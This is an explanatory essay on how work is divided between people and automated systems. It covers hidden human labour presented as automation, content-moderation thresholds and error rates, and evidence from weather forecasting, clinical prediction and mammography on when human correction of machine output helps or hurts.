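The woman who posted the birthday card never saw the keyer, but the Postal Service openly described what keyers did and how many images they handled. This is *disclosed exception handling*, in which the provider tells people that staff settle the cases its machine cannot. Other hidden workers *train a replacement* by producing examples from which a program learns to do more of their job. People's work is *passed off as automation* when the provider leads customers to believe a machine did it.

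The same work can fit more than one description. A keyer's answer can route a card and later help train a better address reader. Batin said her staff had also tagged images for artificial intelligence, but she did not say whether this was to improve the address readers. Whether work is passed off as automation depends on what the provider tells customers, which the workers may not know.

### Who typed the voicemail?

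The British company SpinVox converted voicemail into text messages. Mobile Industry Review's *Can SpinVox spin their way out of this* (2009) quotes the company's website, which said that its system, D2, "knows what it doesn't know" and could call on "human experts". A customer reading this might reasonably have expected people to hear an occasional difficult message.

In July 2009 the BBC reported claims that call-centre staff in South Africa and the Philippines had heard and typed most of Spinvox's messages. News Sniffer's *Voice technology firm under fire* preserves the text of the story. A former call-centre worker told the BBC that the machine understood nothing and that he had to start typing as soon as he heard a message. According to Silicon UK's *Spinvox “Faked” Speech Transcription Service And Broke Privacy*, he had worked in Egypt. The BBC's correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, found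 that the service transcribed the same message five different ways.

A program usually gives the same answer to the same recording, so five versions suggest that several people typed them. But the recordings may have differed slightly, or SpinVox may have changed the program between attempts. Either way, one message is not enough to tell who transcribed the rest. The former worker knew what happened at his own call centre, but he would not have seen any messages that the software handled alone.

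ITPro's *Spinvox fights back in voice message row* reports that SpinVox called the claims "incorrect and inaccurate" and maintained that its software did most of the transcription. In a statement quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *SpinVox Under Fire*, the company said that all speech systems need people to learn, and that its own system did this learning in real time. But if a person types the message a customer receives, that person has done the transcription, even if the program learns from it. SpinVox refused to reveal what proportion of messages it converted automatically, the figure most likely to settle the dispute.

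The secrecy also mattered for privacy. Unlike the address on an envelope, a voicemail may contain things the caller would not want a stranger to hear. SpinVox stated in its entry in the British data protection register that it did not transfer data outside the European Economic Area, which seemed inconsistent with its use of call centres in Africa and Asia. The company denied breaching customers' privacy.

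### Who checked the shopping?

Amazon opened its first Just Walk Out shop in Seattle in 2016. Customers identify themselves at the entrance, take what they want and leave. Cameras and weight sensors record what they pick up, and Amazon emails a receipt afterwards. In April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery shops, several news outlets reported that staff in India had been watching customers shop.

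The reports grew out of a story The Information had published a year earlier. Theo Wayt complained in its follow-up, *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, that other outlets had distorted the original story. That story said that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged that workers did both jobs.

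Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. Staff labelled video for training, checked purchases when the system's confidence was too low, and reviewed a small sample of other visits to measure accuracy. Suppose Amazon requires 95% confidence. If the system's confidence that a customer took a yoghurt is 80%, a person checks the video. At 96%, the system charges her automatically, but staff may study the case later to find out why its confidence was so close to 95%. If the system is wrong at 99%, staff will probably find the mistake only if the visit is in their sample or the customer complains.

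The dispute was mostly about how often people had to step in. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which discloses that AI researcher Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, repeats The Information's figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's target was 20 to 50. Kumar thought 700 sounded high. He said staff had labelled a large share of the early visits to big shops to train the system, but not while it was producing the receipts.

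If Kumar is right, most of the 700 reviews were training work. If most were checks on receipts, people were still doing much of the cashier's job. The target does not show which is true, because Amazon would have wanted to reduce both kinds of work.

Amazon's representatives also described the human role differently. Amazon (2024) said staff did not watch live video to generate receipts. In a statement quoted by Entrepreneur, spokesman Nathan Strauss said employees looked into "a small minority" of visits when the system could not tell what a customer had taken. But according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, Amazon's Jon Jenkins said there was "no factual basis" for claims that the system needed a lot of human intervention.

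The denial about live video and Strauss's statement can both be true, because a person can check a recording after the customer leaves and still decide what she pays. These accounts fit a mixture of training and exception handling better than remote cashiers watching every customer. But Kumar, like SpinVox, would not say what percentage people reviewed, so outsiders could not tell how much of the work people did.

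Kumar said Amazon removed Just Walk Out from large grocery shops mainly because customers there wanted to see a running total as they shopped. Amazon was also changing the layout and products in those shops, which a spokesman said would have required significant retraining. Training work can therefore return after a system seems fully trained. Just Walk Out continued elsewhere, and in January 2026 Amazon reported that other businesses were using it in more than 360 locations.

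### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful figure is the share of results that a person decided before the customer received them. Time records can separate this work from labelling done afterwards. If people are training a replacement, their answers should go into later versions of the program, and the share of cases they handle should normally fall. A fall in the number of cases they handle is weaker evidence, as the Postal Service's figures show, because customers may be using the service less. A company could also let the machine handle a random sample of cases alone and have people grade the results without sending them to customers.

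To determine whether customers were misled, one must also compare the records with what the company told them, including how much human work it implied. SpinVox mentioned its human experts, but if they typed most of the messages, its website gave customers the wrong idea.

Facebook was more direct about M, an assistant it launched in 2015 to make reservations and arrange deliveries. According to Gizmodo (2023), users could not always tell whether a person or a program was helping them. But Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, said publicly that M was "primarily powered by people", with software to support them. Facebook closed M in 2018, after it had served only about 2,000 users.

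## How did online platforms divide review between software and people?

Facebook's M had so few users that people could handle most of their requests, but the company's main site was far too large for that. By 2018 Facebook's staff were reviewing more than two million posts, comments and pictures a day, and users uploaded far more. The big platforms let software remove some material without human review and choose much of what reviewers saw. When reviewers went home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the software had to do more of the work alone, which gives some idea of what the reviewers had been contributing.

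### From upload to appeal

The simplest check compares an upload with material the platform has already banned. Software converts each file into a *hash*, a string of digits that identifies it, and looks for that hash on a list. Bickert and Fishman (2018) explain in *Hard Questions* that Facebook used hashes of pictures, video, sound and text to find terrorist propaganda, and shared them with Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Matching finds only copies of material that somebody has already judged, and one wrong entry on the list can lead the platform to remove every copy of a harmless picture.

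Platforms checked new posts with a classifier, a trained program that scores each post by how likely it is to break a particular rule. Facebook's classifier for terrorist propaganda removed a post automatically only when the score was so high that the company expected the software to be more accurate than its reviewers. Specialist reviewers still judged most posts, starting with the highest scores. According to Bickert and Fishman, this ordering was critical in reducing how long terrorist posts stayed up after users reported them, from 43 hours in early 2018 to 18 hours by the third quarter.

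Platforms can also hide a comment instead of deleting it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, describe a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that scored comments from 0 to 1 and had two thresholds. If a comment scored above the lower threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above the higher one, Facebook deleted it and warned its author. The researchers, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, compared comments from the summer of 2022 that scored just above and just below each threshold. Users whose comments were deleted broke the rules less often afterwards, but hiding comments had little effect.

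Users could report posts that the software had missed. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of enforcement, said the company now ranked posts reported by users together with those found by its software. Meta says a post's place in the queue depends on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. A user whose post was removed could usually appeal and have a reviewer look at it again.

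Reviewers also labelled training data for the classifier through their decisions. A classifier trained only on flagged posts will have few examples of what everybody missed. X, formerly Twitter, also trains its classifiers on random samples of posts, according to its *DSA Transparency Report*.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a platform's classifier gives 80,000 posts a day a score of at least 0.6. Software immediately removes those above a higher threshold, and reviewers judge the rest. These invented figures show how many of the posts break the rules.

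| Score | Posts a day | Rule-breaking | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 600 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 |

If each reviewer can judge 200 posts a day, the choice of threshold has these effects.

| Removal threshold | Automatic removals | Harmless posts among them | Posts left for reviewers | Reviewers needed |
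|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 100 | 70,000 | 350 |
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 700 | 60,000 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 40,000 | 6,700 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 0.60 | 80,000 | 34,700 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong about one post in ten, they will make 1,000 errors on the posts that score between 0.90 and 0.95, while automatic removal would make only 600. On the posts that score between 0.80 and 0.90, they will make 2,000 errors, while automatic removal would make 6,000. Facebook's policy for terrorist propaganda would therefore set the threshold for automatic removal at 0.90.

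Suppose a lockdown leaves the platform with 200 of its 300 reviewers. It can lower the threshold to 0.80, in which case the software will remove 6,000 more harmless posts a day, or keep it at 0.90 and leave 20,000 posts unreviewed. If the unreviewed posts are a typical half of the lowest band, 6,000 of them will break the rules and stay up. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, because the classifier's scores don't measure how much harm each one does.

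### Who measured the mistakes?

Most figures on the scale and accuracy of moderation come from the companies. In a November 2018 note, included in a file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that about 30,000 people enforced the company's rules and that its review teams made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. He did not explain how Facebook had measured this. Koetsier's *300,000 Facebook Content Moderation Mistakes Daily, Report Says* describes a New York University report that put the volume at three million items a day. The 300,000 figure comes from multiplying that volume by Zuckerberg's error rate, not from an audit of the decisions.

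Zuckerberg gave no time per item either, and his 30,000 people included some who did not review posts. If half of them reviewed posts, two million items a day would have meant about 130 decisions each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. Three million would have meant 200 each, or one every two and a half minutes. The real pace was probably faster, because not everybody worked every day and long videos left less time for other posts.

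Software made many more decisions than people did. Meta told the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even if 99% were correct, that would leave a million mistakes a day.

Facebook also published a proactive detection rate, the share of removed posts that software had found before any user reported them. For hate speech, it rose from 24% in the first reports to 95% in the second quarter of 2020. The rate leaves out posts that stayed up, so it can be high even if Facebook misses most hate speech. In March 2021, Facebook employees estimated internally that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by The Verge Today (2021).

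The Journal also reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints. Fewer complaints would raise the detection rate even if the software had not improved. Rosen replied that counting removals was the wrong way to judge the company's efforts. On the 2020 call he had said he wanted to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

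Facebook promised an outside audit of its published numbers, and executives discussed an independent assessment in Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022). Such an audit can confirm how many posts the company removed, but not whether it was right to remove them.

### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 Google warned that its automated systems were not always as accurate as human reviewers and that YouTube might remove some videos that broke no rules, as ITPro's *Coronavirus forces social media to rely heavily on AI moderation* reports. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company could either remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check or let the software remove more without review. It chose the second option, accepting lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more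 than tripled.

The totals below are YouTube's own, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Verge Today.

| YouTube videos | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
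| Reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but won twice as often. The appeal rate may understate the increase in mistakes, because creators had less reason to appeal. YouTube normally penalises creators with "strikes", and even one stops them from posting for a week, but while reviewers were away it gave no strikes for most removals that nobody had reviewed. The 161,000 reinstated videos are a rough minimum for the number of wrongful removals, since creators did not appeal about 97% of removals. Some of the reinstatements may have followed appeals from an earlier quarter.

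In September 2020, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times why the company was bringing reviewers back. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reproduces the interview. Mohan said the software was good at finding videos that might be harmful but often not so good at deciding which ones to remove. YouTube's own account supports him, since its reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, a large number compared with the 6.1 million videos YouTube removed at the start of 2020. But the software was fast, and more than half of the videos removed in the second quarter came down before anyone had watched them.

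Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reports that the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million between the first and second quarters. He attributes the increase to better detection software and wider automation in several languages, including English, Spanish and Arabic. Over the same period, the number for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000.

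Reviewers could not judge such graphic material at home with their families around them. Their absence also limited the software, which can remove identical copies of a picture that a reviewer has banned. As reviewers returned, the numbers on Instagram, which Facebook also owns, recovered. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) gives third-quarter increases from 277,400 to 1.3 million for suicide and self-injury, and from 481,000 to 1.0 million for child nudity and sexual exploitation.

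But the missing reviewers do not explain the whole fall. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, Facebook's figure for suicide and self-injury had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the drop came before the first full quarter of lockdown. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* shows that the company also revised some of its 2020 figures for this category.

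Facebook's figures are of little use for measuring wrongful removals, because the company often could not offer appeals that spring. Users could still say that they disagreed, but staff looked at these responses in aggregate to find problems. Facebook also did not measure the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence that quarter.

Social media use and misinformation surged at the same time, according to EFF, a digital rights group, and the Cato Institute notes that platforms had broadened their misinformation rules. YouTube had also chosen to remove more videos when it was unsure whether they broke its rules. Its 50% reinstatement rate therefore reflects software under a stricter removal policy and doesn't show how the same software would have performed under the old one. A fairer test would have asked reviewers to judge random samples of the videos that software removed without human review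 and of those it left up.

### Judges or rule-followers?

Mohan regarded reviewers as judges of context. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg gave examples of the problems they faced: a nude photograph may be historically important, a gun for sale may be a paintball gun, and somebody who repeats a racial slur may be condemning it. Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's policy team, gave another on the 2020 call. The company was about to ban blackface, but a user might post a picture of a politician in blackface to criticise him.

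According to the same note, Facebook wrote its internal guidelines to reduce subjectivity and make reviewers' decisions as consistent as possible. The guidelines listed 18 types of graphically violent content to remove, including visible internal organs and charred people. A reviewer who has a couple of minutes to find the right entry has little time to investigate who posted something and why. She may also lean towards the software's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias.

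Reviewers need judgement even when the rules are detailed, because they still have to work out whether someone is using a slur or condemning it. But even good judgement may have little effect on the system. In one Oversight Board case, Meta's matching software had removed many copies of a picture that broke no rules. Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and reviewers agreed with them 210 times. Each of those decisions restored only an individual post, and Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board took up the case.

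There is some evidence that human review takes more account of local circumstances than automated review. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, studied the EU's database of moderation decisions and found that automated enforcement was faster and more uniform across countries, while manual decisions more often applied to particular territories. This may be partly because platforms send people the cases in which national law matters.

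### The division in 2025 and 2026

The database exists because of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, the law requires a platform that restricts a post or account to give the user its reasons and say whether it used automated means. Platforms must also report the error rates of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*.

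TikTok now relies mostly on software. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. TikTok's later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. TikTok (2025) had claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of the year, but those figures excluded comments.

If TikTok's checks are right, about 2.5 million of its automated removals were wrong. But Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the platforms' own reports, finds that TikTok wholly or partly reversed its decisions in 46.2% of 15.4 million user complaints, or about 7.1 million, in the same six months. Complaints can also concern suspended accounts or reduced visibility. This may explain the difference, but the published totals do not show whether it does.

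Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% across the large platforms that disclosed outcomes. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, probably in large part because people complained about different things. According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, experts commissioned by Facebook warned in 2019 against using reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. They wanted the company to publish precision and recall, as search researchers did. Reversal rates leave out wrongful removals that users accepted and rule-breaking posts that stayed up.

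Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether software or a person made a decision. *Rights without reach* (2025), a study by HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse, found that TikTok and X were probably using large-scale automation without labelling it, because the time they took to process reports was so uniform. Uniform timing suggests automation, but a queue with fixed deadlines could also produce it.

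Meta has moved towards removing less content. In December 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, admitted that its error rates were "still too high", according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*. A year later the company estimated that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, as The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports. Meta also found a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence, which it attributed largely to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. Reviewers label the samples Meta uses to estimate prevalence, so the estimate can rise when they learn to recognise more violations, even if users see no more of them.

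## When did an expert's correction improve the result?

Facebook's reviewers restored many posts that software had wrongly removed, but according to Mark Zuckerberg they also made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. An expert who corrects a machine can fix its mistakes but can also make correct answers wrong. Whether the result improves depends on how often she does each and how many mistakes the machine made.

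### The arithmetic of correction

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers from a machine. She fixes 70% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers. The table shows her results with four machines of different quality.

| Machine's errors | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 28 | 8 | 19 | 28 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

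The expert works equally well in every row. With the worst machine, she removes more than 60% of the errors. With the best machine, she leaves five times as many errors as she found, because there were only four to fix among 996 correct answers that she could change by mistake.

If the machine is wrong on a share p of its answers, and the reviewer fixes a share d of the errors and spoils a share a of the correct answers, review reduces the number of errors only if

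p × d > (1 − p) × a.

The left side is the errors she fixes, and the right side is the errors she introduces. For this reviewer, they are equal when the machine's error rate, p, is about 2.8%. If the machine makes fewer errors than that, her corrections make the result worse, even though she is as good at her job as before.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital may accept many needless tests to find one more cancer, so it would have to weigh each error by the harm it does. For quantities such as temperature, corrections improve the forecast if they bring it closer to the truth on average.

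### Forecasters and their models

Weather forecasters have corrected computer forecasts every day for decades, and their corrections can soon be checked against the actual weather. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared the US government's national forecasters with the models they used. For heavy rain, the study used the *threat score*, which divides the number of places where rain was forecast and fell by the number where it was forecast, fell, or both. A perfect forecast scores 1.

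Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two standard American models at predicting an inch or more of rain in the next day. They scored 5% to 15% higher than the European model, which did better than the American ones. Some of the forecasters' advantage may come from timing, since they issued their forecasts five to seven hours after the American models' output arrived and could look at newer observations.

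The forecasters' lead disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with a statistically corrected ensemble. An ensemble combines several models, or several runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions, and the correction adjusts for their usual errors. In 2012 the forecasters' rain forecasts were not significantly better than those of a corrected ensemble available an hour earlier. The corrected European ensemble predicted maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead significantly better than the forecasters did.

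The correction does automatically what an experienced forecaster would otherwise do by hand. For temperature, the program kept a running estimate of each model's error:

new estimate = 98% of the old estimate + 2% of the latest error.

If a model has been 2°F too warm in Denver for months, the program subtracts almost 2°F, so a forecaster who knows about the fault has nothing to add. But with one update a day, the program takes about five weeks to correct for half of a new error, and a forecaster who recognises the change sooner could improve the forecast in the meantime.

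Forecasters helped most when they made large changes to the guidance. They usually started temperature forecasts from model output statistics (MOS), equations that turn a model's output into local forecasts. Small changes to MOS temperatures reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Forecasters also had a large advantage over some of the individual models in predicting three inches or more of rain one day ahead, but not three days ahead. However, the corrected ensemble again matched them on extreme rain, and nobody had tested the large temperature changes against the best corrected guidance.

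### Snellman's warning

Forecasters can also fail by correcting too little. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Leonard Snellman (1977), who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, described colleagues who could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, "put this into words, and go home". He called this "meteorological cancer", a term forecasters still use. He thought incentives encouraged it, because a forecaster usually got blamed for departing from guidance and being wrong, but seldom got praised for departing from it and being right.

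His evidence of decline was thin. It included a slight fall in the quality of Chicago's forecasts over six years, and he admitted he needed more information to be confident of the cause. As a remedy, from December 1975 his region scored each office's rain forecasts against MOS, ranked the offices by how much they improved on MOS, and sent them the results every week.

The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing, but it widened that winter, and their rain forecasts were the best the region had issued. The San Francisco office ranked first, which Snellman attributed partly to satellite film loops that its forecasters could watch continually but the MOS equations did not use. The region had no comparison group of offices without weekly scores, so favorable weather may also have contributed to the forecasters' improvement.

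Whether the forecasters improved on MOS also depended on how the forecasts were scored. At 16 airports, MOS correctly forecast 11% of the occasions when cloud dropped below 1,000 feet, while the forecasters correctly forecast 28%. Low cloud matters a great deal to pilots, but the Weather Service's official scoring method rated the two sets of forecasts about equal.

### Hurricanes and machine-learned models

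In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center first made real-time use of models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the center's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were more accurate than nearly every model that season. The exception was Google DeepMind's model, which was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

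The forecasters could see this model's output for most of the season, and they would have had smaller errors at those ranges if they had copied it. But the model was new, and they had few past results to justify trusting it that much. By 2026 they had a season's results, and the Center had added the model to some of the blends its forecasters consult, but the gap still grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones.

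Part of the gap is deliberate because the Hurricane Center, according to Local 10, gives up some accuracy for consistency. A model can move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours, while forecasters change theirs gradually because officials may be deciding whether to evacuate a city. This raises the average track error, but the people using the forecast may prefer it. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, The Straits Times, 2026), the Center's Dan Brown says specialists have to judge which models best capture a given storm and blend them.

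Forecasters have done better on *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues report that over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models did and scored higher on a measure equivalent to the threat score. Of those seasons, the Center used machine-learned models only in 2025, so this advantage may not last.

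Giving a program the forecasters' words is a more direct way to look for human knowledge. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) trained models on 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings, with and without the Center's written discussions. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the discussions reduced the average error in wind speed forecasts a day ahead from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

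The text therefore contained useful information that the 13 measurements lacked. But forecasters write their discussions at least three hours later and after consulting other models, so some of that information came from newer data and from those models. Even the newest models benefit from automatic correction. *Statistical post-processing*, the technique that caught up with the rain forecasters, also improved the European machine-learned model, according to *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025).

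### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists began asking the same question before computers produced daily forecasts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The predictions were about outcomes such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime, so they could be checked against what happened, unlike MYCIN's prescriptions. In all but one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

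Later research largely confirmed this. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although an interview should have given them information that the formula lacked.

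Meehl saw that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick with the 90%. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, but a person recognises at once that the injury will probably keep him at home.

It is hard to tell a "broken leg", a rare fact that makes the formula's prediction wrong, from a detail that only seems important. When a prediction is yes or no, an expert who overrules the formula is right exactly when the formula is wrong, so her overrides help only if she is right in more than half of them. If the formula is right 83% of the time, she has to find the unusual cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right.

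In 1984, psychologists Dano Leli and Susan Filskov tested a formula that used intelligence tests to identify patients with progressive brain disease. It was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working from the same tests were right in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, their accuracy rose to 75%, still below that of the formula alone.

Studies in other fields found similar results. In a 2009 review of methods for predicting whether sex offenders would reoffend, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which assessors could adjust a formula's score. In all three, the adjusted scores were less accurate than the original ones. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants, and reported in 2018 that the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their recruits left.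 These managers may have valued qualities other than staying in the job, but the researchers found no sign that these recruits were more productive.

In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Planners had adjusted many of the computer's figures, and in three of the companies their adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large changes usually helped, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A planner might make a large change because she knew of an upcoming promotion that the computer's forecast had not included. Small changes were more likely to be tinkering. Novak and colleagues found a similar pattern in temperature forecasts.

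The old pattern has also appeared with language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose advice they were free to use or ignore, and some without it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage was lost when doctors used it.

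### Computers as second readers of mammograms

Early detection software for mammograms was supposed to correct the expert, reversing the usual roles. A radiologist first read the breast X-ray unaided, then looked at the areas the software had marked as suspicious and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. She was not supposed to drop a concern just because the software hadn't marked it, so in principle the software could only add to the cancers she found.

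US regulators approved the first software for marking possible cancers on mammograms in 1998. Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey then reported encouraging results from 12,860 mammograms in Texas. The radiologists found 41 cancers before they looked at the software's marks and eight more afterwards, while the share of women they called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the same radiologist made both readings and knew she would get a second look, which could have made her first one less careful. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began to pay clinics extra for using the software. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

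About five women in 1,000 screened had breast cancer, and radiologists already found about four of them. The software could therefore help only about one woman in 1,000 and could only harm the rest. If it put two marks on each woman's images, a radiologist would have to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for every missed cancer it might reveal.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American clinics and about 429,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted computer-aided detection software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without the software and 4.20 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean about 600 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found.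 Critics could reply that the clinics had only just started using an early version of the software.

Constance Lehman and colleagues answered that objection in 2015 with a study of about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists were used to the software by then, and the extra false alarms had gone, but the software still brought no benefit.

| | With software | Without software |
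|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither study assigned clinics or women to the software at random, so other differences could have affected the comparison. Lehman's group reduced this problem by looking at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. They found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Some may have relaxed when they saw no marks, although the instructions told them not to.

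### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden used newer software to help determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, whereas in the United States usually only one does. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and the program's marks, and they made every decision to call a woman back.

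| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. Some of the extra cancers could have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble, so the researchers also counted the cancers that women discovered before their next screening, which are often dangerous. The rate of these cancers, published in early 2026, was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more.

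The American software added marks to every woman's pictures for radiologists to consider, while the Swedish program helped decide where a second radiologist should look. The Swedish program was also much more accurate, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that accuracy from the effect of the new division of work. The trial showed that the program and radiologists together did better than two radiologists. But it had no group in which the program decided alone, so it did not show that the radiologists improved on the program.

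### A hundred experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. They included only experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could combine tests on medical images with tests on hotel reviews.

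| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The first two rows match Leli and Filskov's result. The AI usually helped the people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows show that the average combines opposite effects. People who were better than the AI tended to gain from its advice, while people who were worse tended to make its answers worse.

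In one team's experiments, which used the same design for both tasks, people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either alone at identifying birds. On the reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. On the birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average.

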